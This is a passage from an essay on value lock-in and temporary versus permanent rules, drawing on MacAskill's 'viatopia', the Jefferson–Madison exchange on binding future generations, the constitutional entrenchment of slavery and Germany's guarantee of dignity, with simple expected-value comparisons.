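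Stocker doubts that a single answer exists. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought some genuine goods exclude one another. Athens and Sparta, for instance, each achieved admirable things that the other could not. He adds that if Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, philosophers in a long reflection might defend whatever their own society depended on. If he is right, the reflection might not reach the 70% reliability that would justify waiting in the example.

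MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim he calls "viatopia", a state from which society could steer itself towards the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. He suggests that in viatopia existential risk would be very low, many moral views would flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. Viatopia drops the requirement that everyone pause to reflect for ten thousand years. It still needs some rules that nobody can easily break, because otherwise a single power could end it.

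### May one generation bind another?

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind the next. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", which means they may use it and enjoy what it produces but may not burden it with their debts after they die. Using a French table of mortality, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After 19 years, the majority that had passed a law would no longer exist. He concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it longer is "an act of force and not of right".

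Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law is no substitute for an expiry date, because repeal is much harder in practice than letting a law run out. The people can't all assemble, their representatives don't represent them equally, and factions and bribery obstruct repeal. Someone who benefits from an old law only has to block change, whereas under Jefferson's expiry rule they would have to win a new vote to keep it.

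Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the same obstacles could prevent the renewal of good laws. If property law lapsed every 19 years, people would fight over who owned what, and property would lose value as each deadline approached. A constitution that expired might leave the country with no government. It would also lose the respect that people give to old institutions, which he thought useful even to the most rational government. He preferred to assume that people consent to existing laws unless they say otherwise. Without such an assumption, he argued, everyone who came of age would have to agree expressly to majority rule before a majority could bind them.

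Madison proposed a different test for debts. The dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and a war against an invader may protect people who aren't yet born. It can therefore be fair for later generations to pay, provided they don't owe more than they received. The debt that France imposed on Haiti in 1825 fails both men's tests. It would have lapsed in 1844 under Jefferson's rule, and it was unjust from the start under Madison's, because Haitians received nothing for it except recognition of an independence they had already won.

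Jefferson and Madison disagreed mainly about what should happen when there is no majority to either renew or repeal a law. Jefferson would let the law lapse, which is better if the law is oppressive, and Madison would keep it, which is better if the law protects people. Jefferson himself held hundreds of people in slavery, and under his scheme slaveholders would have had to renew their slave codes every generation. They would probably have won most of those votes, since the people with the most reason to object couldn't vote.

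In 1824 Jefferson told the English reformer John Cartwright that a new majority may change its predecessors' laws and institutions as it likes. He made one exception, writing that nothing is unchangeable but "the inherent and unalienable rights of man". He didn't free most of the people he enslaved, so his belief in these rights did little for them without a law that somebody would enforce.

### Entrenching slavery and entrenching dignity

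The framers of the US Constitution had already used entrenchment to protect the slave trade. Article I barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and Article V barred any amendment to that clause before then. Delegates from the Deep South had insisted on some protection of this kind. Madison warned at the convention that twenty more years of the trade would cause all the harm anyone could fear from it. South Carolina reopened its ports to the trade near the end of the period, and ships brought in some 40,000 enslaved people in about four years.

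Congress banned the import of slaves from the first day the Constitution allowed. The time limit worked in the sense that the trade's constitutional protection ended on schedule, without a fight over repeal. But the limit applied only to the trade from abroad, and the number of people enslaved in the United States grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

In 1861 Congress tried to protect slavery permanently. Thomas Corwin, a representative from Ohio, proposed a constitutional amendment to try to keep the slave states in the Union. The text, which the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center reproduces, would have barred any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish or interfere with slavery within a state. The Senate passed it by 24 votes to 8, and Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address that he had "no objection" to making the protection "express and irrevocable".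 Seven states had already seceded, and four more soon followed. The amendment needed ratification by 26 states. HistoryNet counts only Ohio and Maryland as having ratified it, though other accounts include Kentucky. In 1865 the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

The Corwin Amendment might not have been irrevocable, since a later generation could have tried to repeal it first and then abolish slavery. It also might not have added much, because the ordinary amendment rules already protected slavery about as well as an explicit ban on abolition could have. Amending the Constitution takes three-quarters of the states, and fifteen states allowed slavery in 1861. If all of them had held firm, they could have blocked an abolition amendment until the Union had sixty states, and it has only fifty today. The rules stopped protecting slavery only because the slaveholding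 states started a war and lost.

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, uses the same device for the opposite purpose. Article 1 begins by stating that human dignity "shall be inviolable" (as translated in the Constitute Project's *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*). Article 79 forbids any amendment that would affect the principles of Article 1 or Article 20, which makes the country a democracy. The drafters remembered March 1933, when the German parliament used the two-thirds majority required for constitutional changes to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament.

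The Basic Law makes this guarantee permanent, but was itself written as a provisional constitution. According to German History in Documents and Images, West Germans hoped to replace it once the country reunited, and its preamble said it was for "a transitional period". Instead it became the constitution of all Germany in 1990. Its last article still says it will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether that constitution would have to keep the guarantee of dignity.

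The Corwin Amendment, which would have protected slavery, and the German guarantee of human dignity were both meant to limit what later majorities could do, so anyone who approves of only one needs a reason other than a dislike of permanence. One reason is that slavery is wrong and respect for dignity is right, which is true, but the amendment's supporters could have said that their view was right too.

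A better reason is that the rules differ in how they affect people's ability to correct mistakes. Slaves couldn't vote, publish or leave, and in much of the South it was a crime to teach them to read. A rule that protected slavery therefore silenced the people most likely to point out that it was a mistake. A guarantee of dignity and democracy protects people who want to object, even to the guarantee itself.

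The German rule still has drawbacks. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would violate the passengers' dignity. Parliament probably couldn't reverse that part of the ruling even by amending the constitution. If the court was wrong, many people could die because of a mistake that voters have no ordinary way to correct. Germans who support the rule accept that risk because they think it is smaller than the risk of another takeover like the Nazis' in 1933.

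### Fixed rules for an open society

MacAskill recognises that keeping society open may require making some things permanent. He calls this the "lock-in paradox" (quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*), because people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He argues that with no rules at all, the ideologies that produce the strongest armies would eventually suppress the rest. He wants to protect free speech and allow fairly free migration, because people who move from one society to another provide some evidence about which is better.

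Keeping choices open can be consistent with making some rules permanent, as the worked example shows. If there is a 25% chance that somebody imposes a terrible rule during the wait, waiting is worth only 2. A protective rule that cut the chance to 5% would raise that to 5.2, so it would be worth having if its drawbacks came to less than 3.2, even if it was permanent and somewhat mistaken.

However, whoever enforces the protective rule can also abuse it. Hanson argues that any central power strong enough to promote a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might itself cause the kind of lock-in MacAskill fears. If an enforcer removed most of the outside danger but had a 20% chance of imposing a terrible rule itself, the gain in the example would disappear. MacAskill suggests, for example, that preventing one culture from dominating the others might require international limits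 on how populous any country can become. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that such a limit could stop people from moving to the countries they prefer, and questions how anyone would enforce it without atrocities if a population grew through births.

Rules that protect criticism, voting and leaving seem much safer to make permanent than rules like this, partly because courts, parliaments and ordinary people can all help enforce them. They aren't neutral, since someone who believes that blasphemy ruins souls will think that making free speech permanent settles the most important question wrongly. But that person can still argue for a different rule under free speech, while a critic living under a permanent ban on blasphemy could not.

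For many other decisions MacAskill recommends "explicitly temporary commitments". New laws and institutions would need renewal after a set period, such as 20 years. If AI made society change very quickly, lawmakers could set the period by the amount of computation done instead of by the calendar. He cites Jefferson's letter and Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements, began to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill says that the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The 1808 clause had a similar effect on the Deep South, so an expiry date can also make it easier to agree to something terrible.

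He thinks temporary commitments suit questions that nobody yet has the wisdom to settle, such as what rights to give AI systems and who may use the resources of space. He also mentions Ord's idea of a clause in new space laws that would make travel beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. More generally, he would like to slow any explosion in AI capabilities, because this would delay many hard-to-reverse decisions at once. But a country that slowed down could lose its lead to one that didn't.

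A temporary rule is the last row of the first table, where a government adopts a rule, learns, and then keeps or drops it. That option is worth 7, while a permanent rule is worth 3. Learning can't make the permanent rule the better choice, because a government that can renew a good rule loses nothing by deciding again. The argument for permanence therefore has to rest on what might go wrong at renewal. MacAskill accepts that people might spend huge resources competing for influence when a commitment comes up for renewal, a concern close to Madison's worry about factions.

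The surer people are that a rule is right, the smaller the danger needed to justify making it permanent. If they are 60% sure, as in the example, a permanent rule is better only if there is more than a 25% chance that somebody will use the renewal to impose a rule worth −10. If they are 99% sure, a chance of about half a per cent is enough. Almost everyone is now at least that sure that slavery is wrong, and the option of bringing it back has no value worth preserving. Reversal is a real danger, as Napoleon showed when he undid France's abolition of slavery in 1802.

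Repeated renewals make the problem worse. If a ban on slavery had to pass a vote every 20 years, with a 99% chance of success each time, it would face 50 votes in a thousand years and have only a 61% chance of surviving them all. So expiry dates are a bad way to protect basic rights. They are better suited to grants of power, where a failed renewal leaves people freer.

Even then, an expiry date helps only if the people who benefit from the power don't control its renewal. The 1933 act that gave Hitler's cabinet its powers was due to expire after four years, but by then the parliament had no opposition members left, and it renewed the act. MacAskill also notes that Jefferson's argument assumes that generations die. If people stopped ageing, the majority that passed a law might never disappear. He suspects that after enough time we should treat someone's future self as a different person,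 whom the earlier self has no right to bind.
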